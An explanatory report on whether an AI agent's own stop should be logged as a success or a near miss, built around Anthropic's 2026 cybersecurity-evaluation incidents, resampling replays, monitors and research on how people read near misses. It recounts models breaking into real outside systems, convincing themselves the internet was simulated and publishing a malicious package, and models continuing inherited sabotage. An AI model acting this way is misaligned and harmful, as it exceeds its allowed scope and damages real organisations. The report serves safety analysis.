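# Should an AI model's own refusal or self-correction be logged as a near miss?

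## What is a near miss, and how does an AI agent stop itself?

In 2026, a research model built by the AI company Anthropic was taking a hacking test that a configuration error had left open to the real internet. The model broke into computer systems outside the test. At its 1,238th action, it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped attacking it, although no person or program had told it to.

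Somebody then has to decide whether to log the ending as a success for the model's training, as a near miss, or as part of a break-in. "Near miss" is a safety engineering term for an event that could have become an accident but did not. Airlines, hospitals and chemical plants record near misses because they are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. These industries define the term somewhat differently, and the differences matter for AI agents because the model that was carrying out the attack in the Anthropic test also ended it.

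### An agent at work

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps and acts through tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists browsers, coding environments and bank accounts among the tools an agent may use. Suppose, for example, that an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to speed up the customer database by removing accounts that nobody has used for three years.

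The agent first writes out its reasoning, which is that it needs to know which tables hold the accounts. This written reasoning is called its chain of thought. The agent then issues a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format, which here contains a query that lists the tables. The model has no direct connection to the database, so ordinary program code around it, known as scaffolding, picks up the text, runs the query and passes the result back to the model. The agent reasons again, issues a call that counts the idle accounts, and gets the answer 41,000.

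The agent continues to alternate between reasoning and action, without anyone typing in between. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the reasoning, the actions and their results. Trajectories can be very long. The runs in the incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026 each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one reached about 1,880 actions.

Next the agent drafts a command that would delete the 41,000 accounts. Before sending it, the agent rechecks the server's name and sees that it is connected to the shop's live database, not the test copy the engineer had mentioned. It discards the command and reports back. This is a self-correction, because the agent had begun to plan a harmful action and stopped unprompted. Declining the task or the step before doing any of it would have been a refusal, and the term "stop" covers both refusals and self-corrections.

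Other safeguards could also have protected the customers. The engineer could have put the agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. A sandbox only works if it is actually sealed. In the Anthropic tests, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines had it. The database could have run a permission check and rejected the deletion because the agent's account was read-only. Or a monitor, a program that reads trajectories and flags or blocks actions, could have blocked the tool call before it ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

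### What other industries count

Aviation uses the loosest definition of a near miss. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed after a misunderstanding between air traffic control and the crew. Koteskey's *ASRS Reporting* recounts that a United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided a similar crash six weeks earlier, but United shared the warning only within the company. Since April 1976, the US space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. It received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA says the reports describe unsafe occurrences, near misses or close calls, hazardous situations and good practice.

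Nothing on that list depends on whether a safeguard worked. One of the reports that Koteskey reproduces came from a pilot who had lost all sense of the aircraft's position. The pilot briefly suspected that the attitude indicator was broken, then trusted it, levelled the wings as the speed passed 190 miles an hour, and climbed away. The pilot's own training saved the flight. ASRS took the report and featured it in its monthly newsletter, and it is about the closest human counterpart to an agent's self-correction in the aviation material. Another report was about a concrete area beside a runway in Los Angeles that looked like a taxiway, and it described no event. The airport responded by enlarging and moving the painted X that marks the area as closed.

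This breadth works for ASRS because people read its reports for the narratives. Charles Billings, who helped found the system, thought it was useful for studying those narratives carefully rather than for counting events.

Hospitals commonly define a near miss more narrowly, as an error that did not reach the patient. For example, it is a near miss if a pharmacist notices that a prescription is ten times too strong and sends it back. If a nurse gives the dose and the patient happens to suffer no harm, many hospitals file the event separately, as one that reached the patient without harm. A typical medical near miss is therefore an error that a barrier stopped. Many hospitals also call this a "good catch", which credits the pharmacist but leaves open why a doctor could enter such a dose.

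The oil and chemical industries wanted numbers, so they had to be more exact. After the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the steelworkers' union create a standard set of indicators for the safety of industrial processes. The result, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, sorts events and conditions into four tiers. The examples below come from a presentation of the standard by API (2024).

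| Tier | What it covers | Examples | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with grave consequences | A death; an evacuation of the community; fire damage above $100,000 | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A recordable injury; fire damage above $2,500 | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stopped short of Tiers 1 and 2 | A demand on a safety system; a reading outside safe operating limits | Internal |
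| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Training completed on schedule; inspection of safety-critical equipment | Internal |

Near misses belong in Tier 3. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body that coordinates its guidance with API's, defines a near miss in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) as an unwanted event that could have harmed people, property, equipment or the environment if the circumstances had been slightly different. The guide also specifies how to classify demands on a safety system, which the other two fields leave to custom. Such a demand is a near miss if the system works, or if it fails but the release stays below the Tier 2 thresholds.

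So it counts as a near miss when a pressure relief valve opens as it should, or when an interlock (an automatic cut-out) detects high pressure in a polyethylene reactor and stops the reaction. For mechanical shutdown systems, CCPS advises companies to count every valid signal to shut down, whether or not the device responds.

Some entries on the CCPS list involve no demand on a safety system. During one inspection, workers found an emergency vent pipe completely blocked with iron scale. During another job, they found a rupture disc, a plate meant to burst under excess pressure, with its shipping cover still in place. Nothing had happened in either case, but the protection would probably have failed when it was needed.

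The definition also has limits that are easy to overlook when applying it to another field. CCPS excludes shutdown systems that protect only machinery and don't help prevent a release. A controller's routine adjustments to keep the temperature within its normal range don't count either. An event can count only if a reading leaves the operating limits or a safety system has to act. The event must also have had "reasonable potential to escalate" into serious consequences. An agent's refusal to delete a database it has no means of reaching would not meet that condition, even if the refusal was correct.

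Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that, as of July 2025, the field had reached no consensus on the meaning of "incident". They use the word for both events that caused harm and near misses, while Ezell and colleagues reserve it for events that led to harm. The narrower sense is more useful for a log because engineers will want to count harmful events and near misses separately. This report therefore uses "incident" for an event in which harm or unauthorised access occurred, and "near miss" for an event that could have become an incident but did not.

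### Barriers and their holes

A barrier is anything that can keep a hazard from causing harm. CCPS describes eight layers of protection for a chemical plant, from basic process design through alarms and automatic shutdowns to dikes, catch tanks and emergency crews. In the database run, the barriers were the agent's own judgment and any safeguards the engineer had placed behind it, such as a read-only account or a monitor. A backup would have limited the loss afterward.

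The British psychologist James Reason devised the standard model of how such layers fail, in which each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. Some holes come from a slip by the person at the controls, while others come from a decision by a designer or manager and lie dormant for years. A hazard that passes through one slice is usually stopped by the next, but an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. In Reason's account the holes also open, close and move, and the first edition of API's standard included a "spinning disk" version of the model beside the static one. CCPS acknowledges that the model oversimplifies but still uses it to show where protection is weak.

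Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that fit this picture well, with holes in several layers of defence. Nobody had carefully validated every route to the internet before the tests began, and nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. The prompt set no limits on where the models could search. The models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the bare model could do. The models still had their safety training, so their own judgment remained as a barrier. Anthropic later set a demanding standard for that single layer, writing that its Claude models "should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

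A demand is an occasion on which a barrier has to work. Engineers count demands even when the barrier holds, because each one was also a chance for it to fail. If a relief valve has opened ten times in a year and protected the plant each time, the pressure has still risen too high ten times, and the valve's success doesn't explain why.

A barrier is the last one if no later barrier would have prevented the harm. CCPS uses a similar phrase, "last line of defense", for the automatic systems that shut a process down just before a hazardous release. That phrase refers to a position in the plant's design, and relief devices and dikes still stand behind those systems to reduce the damage. For a particular event, position matters less than which barriers were working that day. An agent's judgment comes early in the order, before the permission check and any monitor that blocks tool calls. If the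 shop's engineer had given the agent a read-only account, the deletion would have failed anyway, and the agent's second look at the server name only saved some time. If the account had full rights and nobody had set up a monitor or a backup, the same second look was the only thing protecting 41,000 customers, even though the two trajectories could be identical word for word.

### Five points at which an agent can stop

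An agent can stop at any point from reading the task until the damage is complete. Five of these points are worth distinguishing, and the database run, with a few changes, gives an example of each.

1. At the request: the engineer asks the agent to wipe the live database, and the agent declines without opening it.
2. In its reasoning: the agent starts to plan the deletion, notices in its chain of thought that the server is live, and gives up the plan.
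3. With a command written but not sent: the agent saves a complete deletion script to a file and never runs it.
4. After a first harmful step: the agent switches off the nightly backup to prepare for the deletion, then switches it back on and goes no further.
5. After harm: the agent deletes 2,000 accounts, sees orders failing, and halts with 39,000 still to go.

An agent that stops when it receives a request has refused it, while stopping later is self-correction. The two can be hard to tell apart, because an agent that considers a single step and turns it down before planning it has refused that step. Unsent commands are also rarer than they may seem, because the scaffolding normally runs a tool call as soon as the model issues it. An unsent command is therefore either a draft in the chain of thought or a file that the agent prepared but didn't use.

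The most important distinction for the log is between a first step towards harm and harm itself. If an agent switches off a backup for two minutes and restores it before anything is lost, it has made a loss possible but hasn't caused one. But logging in to a stranger's server with a password found online is already an incident, because the access is unauthorised even if the agent only looks around and then decides to leave.

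By that test, the Anthropic research model stopped at the fifth point. Anthropic reports that the model had already used access tokens and passwords to get into an outside system, downloaded files and inserted a script for remote control. The log should therefore record an incident. "Near miss" could apply only to the further damage the model would have done if it had continued.

An agent can express a doubt in its chain of thought and still go ahead. Claude Mythos 5, another of the models in the Anthropic tests, planned to publish a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Early in the run it reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", according to Anthropic. It then convinced itself that the internet it was using was simulated. More than 1,300 actions later it published the package, which ran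 on 15 real systems. Anyone who had read only the early passage would have taken it for a self-correction.

A run can also end before the damage is complete without the agent stopping itself. The Mythos 5 run ended because its session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. Similarly, when an agent gives up because a permission check blocked it, the log should record the check as the barrier that worked.

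## When an agent stopped during a real attack, how likely was it to stop?

In July 2026, Anthropic presented it as a hopeful sign that its research model had stopped during an attack. By September, the company had replayed the run from the point where the model stopped, and in most replays the model continued the attack.

### From a dead target to action 1,238

The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. The model reached its targets through a gateway. The targets had internet access, so the model could get online by routing its traffic through them, although the prompt had ruled this out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces what happened next, one action at a time.

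The model worked on its intended target for the first 471 actions. The target machine was set to run for only 24 hours, so the test environment then shut it down automatically. The model discovered at action 486 that its target was offline, went looking for it, and ended up on the public internet.

Between actions 597 and 628, the model tested whether the internet it was using was real, deliberating for roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A security certificate exactly matched the genuine, publicly known one, which was good evidence that the internet was real. Other signs seemed to suggest it was fake. A well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real round trip. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

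When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Anthropic also showed the evidence, one piece at a time, to a separate copy of the model. The copy classified 66% of it as pointing to the real internet, compared with only 31% for the model during the run.

The model then scanned the network addresses around its old target and assumed the live machines there were targets set up for other contestants. Starting at action 772, it tried to break into several of them and succeeded with one. According to Anthropic's July account, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and used basic techniques, such as reading passwords from an exposed debugging page. It was still working through neighbouring applications when it came across the real company's name, and it stopped at action 1,238.

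The model stopped after the break-in, so it could only prevent further harm. In its July account, Anthropic still called recognising a real target and stopping unprompted "the behavior we most want to see", and noted that only the newest of the three models involved had done so. Anthropic added that this model had gone too far before stopping, and that the company would need more tests to be confident that newer models behave better. That caution was justified, because a single run can show that a model is able to stop but not how often it would.

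### Replaying the moment

A language model's output can vary between runs because the software draws each token at random, using probabilities the model assigns. A different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different plan, so a transcript records only one of many runs that could have followed from the same beginning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is therefore not enough to explain a model's decision. They propose resampling, or regenerating the text many times from a chosen point and comparing the outcomes. In their study of four models in an invented blackmail scenario, they ran 100 continuations for each sentence they examined.

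Resampling an agent takes more work, because its actions need results. For the stop at action 1,238 it went roughly like this:

1. The researchers cut the transcript just before the stop and discard the rest.
2. They give the model what remains as its own history, including the task, the earlier reasoning and every tool result.
3. The model writes new reasoning and a new action.
4. Another Claude model plays the part of the outside world and writes a plausible result for that action.
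5. The model continues in this way for up to 10 actions.
6. An AI grader reads the continuation and judges whether the model de-escalated, which here means backing away from the attack.
7. The researchers repeat the process from the same point and count how often the model de-escalates.

The research model de-escalated in 5.5% of replays. In the rest, it had the same history and company name but was still going when the replay ended. Anthropic concluded that the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

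Anthropic also resampled a single turn from action 764, just before the attacks on the neighbouring machines began. The research model almost never held back, so the decision to attack was not a fluke of the same kind.

### What made it stop more or less often

Researchers can also use resampling to test causes, by changing one thing in the transcript before replaying it and seeing whether the rate changes. In some replays, Anthropic changed the details of the company. In others, it used a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's reasoning that the model continues as if it had written it.

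| Change before the replay | Replays that de-escalated within 10 actions |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.5% |
| Company details edited to look fictitious | 0% |
| Prefill stating that the situation is real | 100% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |

Whether the model stopped therefore depended on evidence that the company was real. To its credit, it stopped 100% of the time when its reasoning began from that fact. But when it had only the company's name to go on, it seldom worked out that the company was real.

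The model stopped more often with the neutral prefill than with no prefill, even though the neutral prefill made no claim about what was real. Inserting any text may change what the model does next, which is a reason to interpret the results for the other two prefills with some care. The model would not necessarily stop 100% of the time if it reached the same conclusion unaided.

Recognising that one target was real did not end the danger. In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the earlier deliberation and showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model read the evidence correctly and never attacked those targets, but it then always began searching for others that might be simulated. It gave up far more readily when Anthropic offered it a penalty-free way to end the task. The model's recognition may have been unstable even in the original run. Anthropic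 inserted questions at many points in the transcript about whether the targets were real. The model consistently answered yes just after action 1,238, but only about 10% to 30% of the time at a few later points.

Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in a separate incident, responded to different evidence. It already knew that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the share of replays in which the model acted against the target fell only from about 69% to about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

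More realistic evidence made Claude Mythos 5, which published the booby-trapped package, more likely to say the target might be real but no more likely to stop. Just before the model committed to that plan, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it said this from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned its original route only when a tool result explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

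An engineer who wants to make such stops more common therefore needs to know which fact the model was missing. A clear statement of what was in scope would probably have helped Opus 4.7 most, while the research model needed the information that the company was real.

### Why stopping late is hard

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept attacking largely because it was already attacking. To test this, the researchers replayed the model's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a user message telling the model to touch only the systems explicitly named in the task.

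The model stopped 90% of the time when this reminder was the latest thing in the transcript, and 0% of the time without a reminder. After the reminder, one turn of the model's own activity lowered the rate to 55%, two turns to 45% and three to 40%. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

The reminder was just as clear after three turns as it had been at first, but by then the model's context showed it carrying on after reading the reminder. If three turns can more than halve the effect of an explicit instruction, stopping should be much harder for a model that has been attacking for hundreds of actions, especially without a reminder. The research model had been attacking its neighbours for over 460 actions before it stopped.

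Replays with other models support the same conclusion. At action 764, before the attacks on the neighbouring machines, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to proceed about 85% of the time. At action 1,238, neither model de-escalated in any replay. The first measure covers a single turn and the second up to ten, but that difference alone can't easily explain the gap, because more turns give a model more chances to back away.

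Momentum doesn't affect every model equally. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the agents' original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly did too when it could reason before acting. Reasoning may therefore help a model change course, but it doesn't guarantee it. Mythos 5 and the research model both reasoned at length, and much of their reasoning explained away the evidence.

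### One chance in 18, or many chances?

An agent with a 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions has further chances to stop if it keeps working. How likely it is to stop eventually depends on how the chances in each set of ten actions are related.

Suppose first that the windows are independent, so the model has a 5.5% chance of stopping in every window of ten actions. The share of runs still going after *n* windows is then 0.945 to the power *n*, which is 51% after 12 windows (120 actions) and 6% after 50. Such an agent would do too much damage, but it would eventually stop in almost every run.

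Now suppose the outcome is already settled when the replay begins. In 5.5% of runs the model has reasoned its way to a state in which it will stop, and the other 94.5% will continue however long one waits.

Many cases fall between these extremes. For example, half the runs might have an 11% chance of stopping in each window and the other half no chance, which again averages 5.5% in the first window.

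| Windows of ten actions | Still going if every window is an independent 5.5% chance | Still going if half the runs have an 11% chance per window and half have none | Still going if 5.5% of runs stop and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 12 | 51% | 62% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 6% | 50% | 94.5% |

Anthropic's experiment measured only the first row, which is the same in all three cases. The company writes that the decisions could be independent or correlated, and that it is unsure which is more likely.

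The momentum effect is evidence for correlation. A model that has just continued is more likely to continue again, and once the research model had decided that the internet was a replica, it interpreted later evidence on that assumption. But a model may also abandon a settled view suddenly. New evidence can cause this, as the company's name did at action 1,238. Compaction, in which the scaffolding shortens a transcript that has grown too long for the model to read, might also cause it. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers saying they might was near zero for hundreds of actions, then jumped to about 40% after the second compaction. These were answers to questions rather than stops, but they suggest that a model's view can hold steady for a long time before it shifts.

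Longer replays could help settle this. If the chances of stopping in each window are independent, about 5.5% of the runs that continue through 12 windows should stop in the next one. In the half-and-half case, about 2% should, and if every outcome is fixed in advance, none should. But a replay of 130 actions depends far more on invented tool results than a replay of ten.

The independent case also assumes that the rate stays at 5.5%, but Anthropic measured that rate when the model could see a real company's name. When the company looked fictitious, the model didn't stop in any replay. A run that never came across such a clear sign that the company was real might have almost no chance of stopping in any window.

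### How far to trust the 5.5%

The invented tool results are a weakness even in short replays. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating what AI models have done, explains that researchers resort to them because an agent may have dealt with live outside services, which makes an exact repeat impossible even with a full transcript and a copy of the files. In this case an exact repeat would also have meant attacking the company again. The research model stopped less often when things looked fake, so if the invented results were less convincing than the real ones, 5.5% is probably too low.

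The AI graders also add some uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers read outputs that the graders had flagged but could not check every judgment by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should err in much the same way in each condition. The contrast between 0% and 100% is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 5.5%.

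Anthropic warns that a model may misbehave in a replay partly because it is continuing misbehaviour already in the transcript. This is hardly a flaw for the research model at action 1,238, because the original run had the same history. But the 5.5% doesn't measure how often a fresh run would get that far, or how often it would turn back earlier.

This problem is bigger when another model takes over the transcript. From action 1,238, Claude Mythos 5.1 de-escalated in about 14% of replays and Mythos 5 in under 1%, while the six other Claude models that Anthropic tried never did. All of these models were continuing an attack they hadn't begun, which can change how a model behaves. In a trading simulation by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to their assigned goal for 30 steps under pressure to abandon it, but they generally strayed further when they took over from a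 weaker model that had already strayed.

A model that inherits a history of harmful actions doesn't always continue them, though. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models transcripts in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Yet Opus 4.7 was among the models that never backed away from the attack at action 1,238. Whether a model continues harmful actions it didn't start seems to depend heavily on what those actions were.

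Models can also sometimes tell that a history is not their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed models transcripts of misaligned behaviour and asked whether they had written the earlier turns. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not, but the researchers had no real examples of its own misbehaviour to check for false alarms. Some of the clues were trivial. In one set of transcripts, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags inserted by the testing software as a reason for its answer. A model that notices such clues might stop because the transcript looks odd, or carry on because it thinks it is being tested.

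Prefills raise a similar doubt about the edited replays. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a study of how models react to their own output, warns that a prefilled model is in an unfamiliar state and that what it does there is not the same as its natural behaviour. In the blackmail study, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning had little effect on the outcome, while sentences the model had produced itself through resampling had much larger effects. Anthropic's prefills clearly did have an effect. A closer test of the research model would be to collect replays in which it concluded unaided that the company was real, and count how many ended in a stop.

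The most basic limit is that all these replays branch from one transcript. More replays would give a more precise rate at action 1,238, but measuring how models behave at other companies, on other tasks or at other moments requires complete runs from the beginning. Those runs can rank models quite differently, since a model can be good at avoiding harmful actions but poor at stopping once it has started, or the reverse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12% of runs, the lowest share of the eight models tested, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. At action 1,238, however, Mythos 5.1 was the model most likely to stop, and Sonnet 5 never stopped.

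Complete runs have been rarer outside simulations. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. This measures how often agents start taking such action, which replays from the middle of an attack cannot measure.

Anthropic itself ran the replays of the research model. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has argued that outside investigators need to be able to run the models involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour themselves, according to The Decoder. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and staff.

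## Is a stop a safety success or a near miss?

Anthropic's research model backed away from its attack in only 5.5% of replays. Even if an agent stopped every time, engineers could disagree about whether to log each stop as a success, because the model did what its developer trained it to do, or as a near miss, because only the model's decision prevented the harm.

### The case for success

Developers foresee harmful requests and train models to decline them. If someone asks a chatbot for help getting into a neighbour's bank account and it declines, the training has worked. The refusal is not a near miss, just as a driver who stops at a red light has not had a near miss.

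Researchers who study agents often count self-correction in the agent's favour. This is reasonable, because an agent that never corrected itself would hardly be safer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a study of agents on standard tests, used language models to search the agents' logs for behaviours including self-correction, which it treated as successful recovery from an error. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) tells analysts to look for phrases such as "wait" and "on second thought", and also for the opposite behaviour, in which an agent repeats a failed attempt without changing its strategy.

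Most self-corrections have nothing to do with harm. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a monitor that watches teams of agents and raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. One team was working on an algebra problem whose answer was 11. The agent checking the work got 13, then redid the algebra and confirmed 11, but the monitor had already raised the alarm. The monitor gave false alarms on only 4 of 169 safe runs, but at that rate a company with a million safe runs a day would get about 24,000 false alarms daily.

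*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* reports that models often refused in capture-the-flag exercises. If engineers logged every refusal as a near miss, they would struggle to find the case in which an agent almost deleted a live database.

*Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, gives this side some support. Safety-I is the traditional view that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators study accidents and near misses. Safety-II holds that a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, so investigators also study ordinary successful work. Hollnagel argues that people constantly adjust to shortages, interruptions and unclear instructions, and that the same kinds of adjustment usually produce good results and occasionally produce accidents. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 attempts, someone who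 studies only the failure ignores 9,999 examples of how it works.

Safety-II supports calling a stop a success, but a Safety-II investigator would still want to know what the agent noticed and how to help it notice the same thing again. Anthropic did this kind of study with edited replays, which showed that the research model stopped when its reasoning began from the fact that the situation was real. However, the theory fits that model less well because Hollnagel had in mind work that normally goes right, and the model normally continued its attack.

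### The case for near miss

The argument for calling a stop a near miss is that an earlier barrier had already failed. In the Anthropic tests, isolation from the internet failed before any model had to make a judgment. Anthropic expects Claude to behave well when other layers fail, and by that standard a stop in such a test means that a late barrier was needed. The model's judgment acts before any permission check or monitor, but it is still late because the barrier that should have kept the hazard out has already failed. An engineer who finds that an agent has stopped should therefore ask how it got so close to the hazard.

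The same judgment may also fail next time. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one test. A decision to stop may not be enough if the agent has no way to end its task. In another incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the exercise, according to Anthropic.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incident records. In 13 of them, the agent carried on rather than stopping or asking for help. Five gave no information either way, and the remaining four included the research model's stop. These figures can't show how often agents carry on, because people usually write incident reports after something has gone wrong. That bias is a reason to log stops. If an agent stopped nine times, then went ahead and caused harm the tenth time,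 a system that logs only harmful events would contain only the tenth case.

Calling a stop a near miss also draws attention to how often the agent comes close to causing harm. Suppose an agent comes close to deleting live data 200 times a year and stops 99% of the time. The company should expect two deletions a year. It could cut that to one every five years by raising the stop rate to 99.9% or by reducing the close calls from 200 to 20. An engineer who records stops only as successes may overlook the second option.

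### How people interpret near misses

The choice of label matters partly because it can affect what readers do next. In a study of how people judge human near misses, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed significantly differently.

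In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change decisions. In one experiment, all participants received data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. The same odds felt less dangerous to them, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

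NASA's history suggests that this matters outside the laboratory. Foam debris had hit space shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, but in 2003 it struck Columbia during launch and caused the damage that destroyed it. Research by Peter Madsen, reported in the engineering magazine Design World, found that NASA catalogued near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Columbia launched at a time when staff were reporting few near misses.

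*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes two ways of interpreting a near miss. People who see a disaster that did not occur tend to conclude that they are resilient and take more risks, while those who see a disaster that almost happened tend to feel vulnerable and take more precautions. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because of where the trees happen to stand. The owner could conclude that the house is safe or that only the trees saved it.

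Two experiments on hurricanes show how this affects decisions:

- Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with near-miss information were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for the general public and for people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters, so expertise may offer little protection.
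- Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared people who had no near-miss information, people who read about a harmless near miss, and people who read about one with obvious bad news attached. Those who read about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. They were also more optimistic, although their general appetite for risk was no different.

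AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, says the research is "unequivocal" that people find near misses more reassuring than alarming. Other studies show that this claim is too strong.

In *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation* (2023), Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues partly replicated the effect with 241 people, most of them from the Milan area. In 2018 a severe storm caused floods across northern Italy, but the Seveso, a river that regularly floods parts of Milan, did not overflow. Participants who read about this and saw a photograph of the dry riverbed rated the flood risk at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.47 in the control group. The effect was much the same for people who lived in flood-prone areas. But the near-miss and control groups did not differ significantly in their intentions to protect their homes or buy insurance. In a statistical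 model, the near miss affected intentions only indirectly, by lowering perceived risk.

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, got a different result from 160 people playing for real money. Participants traded insurance against a loss of 18 units of the game's currency, which occurred if a roulette wheel stopped on one particular field out of 18. A near-loss was a spin that stopped right beside that field. People who valued the insurance on their own did not change their valuations significantly after a near-loss. In a market with other players, buyers became more cautious, offering about 0.26 units more for insurance, compared with an average bid of about 2.2. Heinrich and colleagues point out that the earlier studies relied on hypothetical scenarios without a market. Participants in their experiment could also see the wheel's odds in print, which left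 little room for a false sense of safety.

Evidence from real storms is mixed as well. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 871 Florida residents as the hurricane approached in 2019, and 255 of them again months after it had missed the state. They were less worried the second time. But people would probably worry less after any storm had gone, and the study had no comparison group to separate that relief from the effect of a near miss. Dillon also cites a 1998 study of South Carolina, which found that residents who had evacuated unnecessarily for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 gave that experience little weight when Hurricane Fran approached.

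These experiments need to be applied with care, partly because none of them involved engineers reading agent logs. Their definition of a near miss is also narrower. The psychologists define it as a disaster avoided by chance, while CCPS also counts events in which a safety system worked as it should. The experiments therefore apply best to stops that depended heavily on luck, such as the research model's, and less well to refusals that a model makes almost every time.

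They still give a good reason to record what would have happened if the agent hadn't stopped. A reader could easily find "The agent noticed that the server was live and cancelled the deletion" reassuring. The danger is much harder to overlook in "The agent cancelled a command that would have deleted 41,000 accounts, and there was no backup," which describes the same event.

### Can a stop be both?

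One reply is that both sides are right, because the barrier succeeded and the system had a near miss. An engineer can then give the model credit and still look for what went wrong upstream.

The compromise doesn't settle which stops to count. CCPS counts the opening of a relief valve but not the routine adjustments of a temperature controller. An agent, however, uses the same judgment to choose every command in an ordinary run and to halt the run when something goes badly wrong. Counting every decision against a harmful option could give a careful agent dozens of near misses in an afternoon, while counting none would leave the cancelled database deletion out of the record. People can still dispute where routine control ends and an emergency begins, but this is progress because facts about the run can help answer that question.

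The comparison with a relief valve also fails when the agent creates the danger, because a valve doesn't raise the pressure it releases. An agent that drafts a deletion for the wrong server and then cancels it has created the hazard and also acted as the barrier. Saying only that the barrier succeeded is accurate, but it omits the agent's original error.

### Three questions about a stop

These problems suggest asking where the hazard came from, how far the run had gone, and what barriers remained.

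A hazard can come from a user, from planted text or from the agent's own plan. Harmful requests from users are a normal part of running a public service, and the model acts only as a barrier when it declines them. Planted text is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page, email or file for the agent to read (prompt injection). If such text reaches the agent, any filter in front of the agent has failed. If the agent came up with the harmful plan itself, engineers need to examine the plan as well as the stop.

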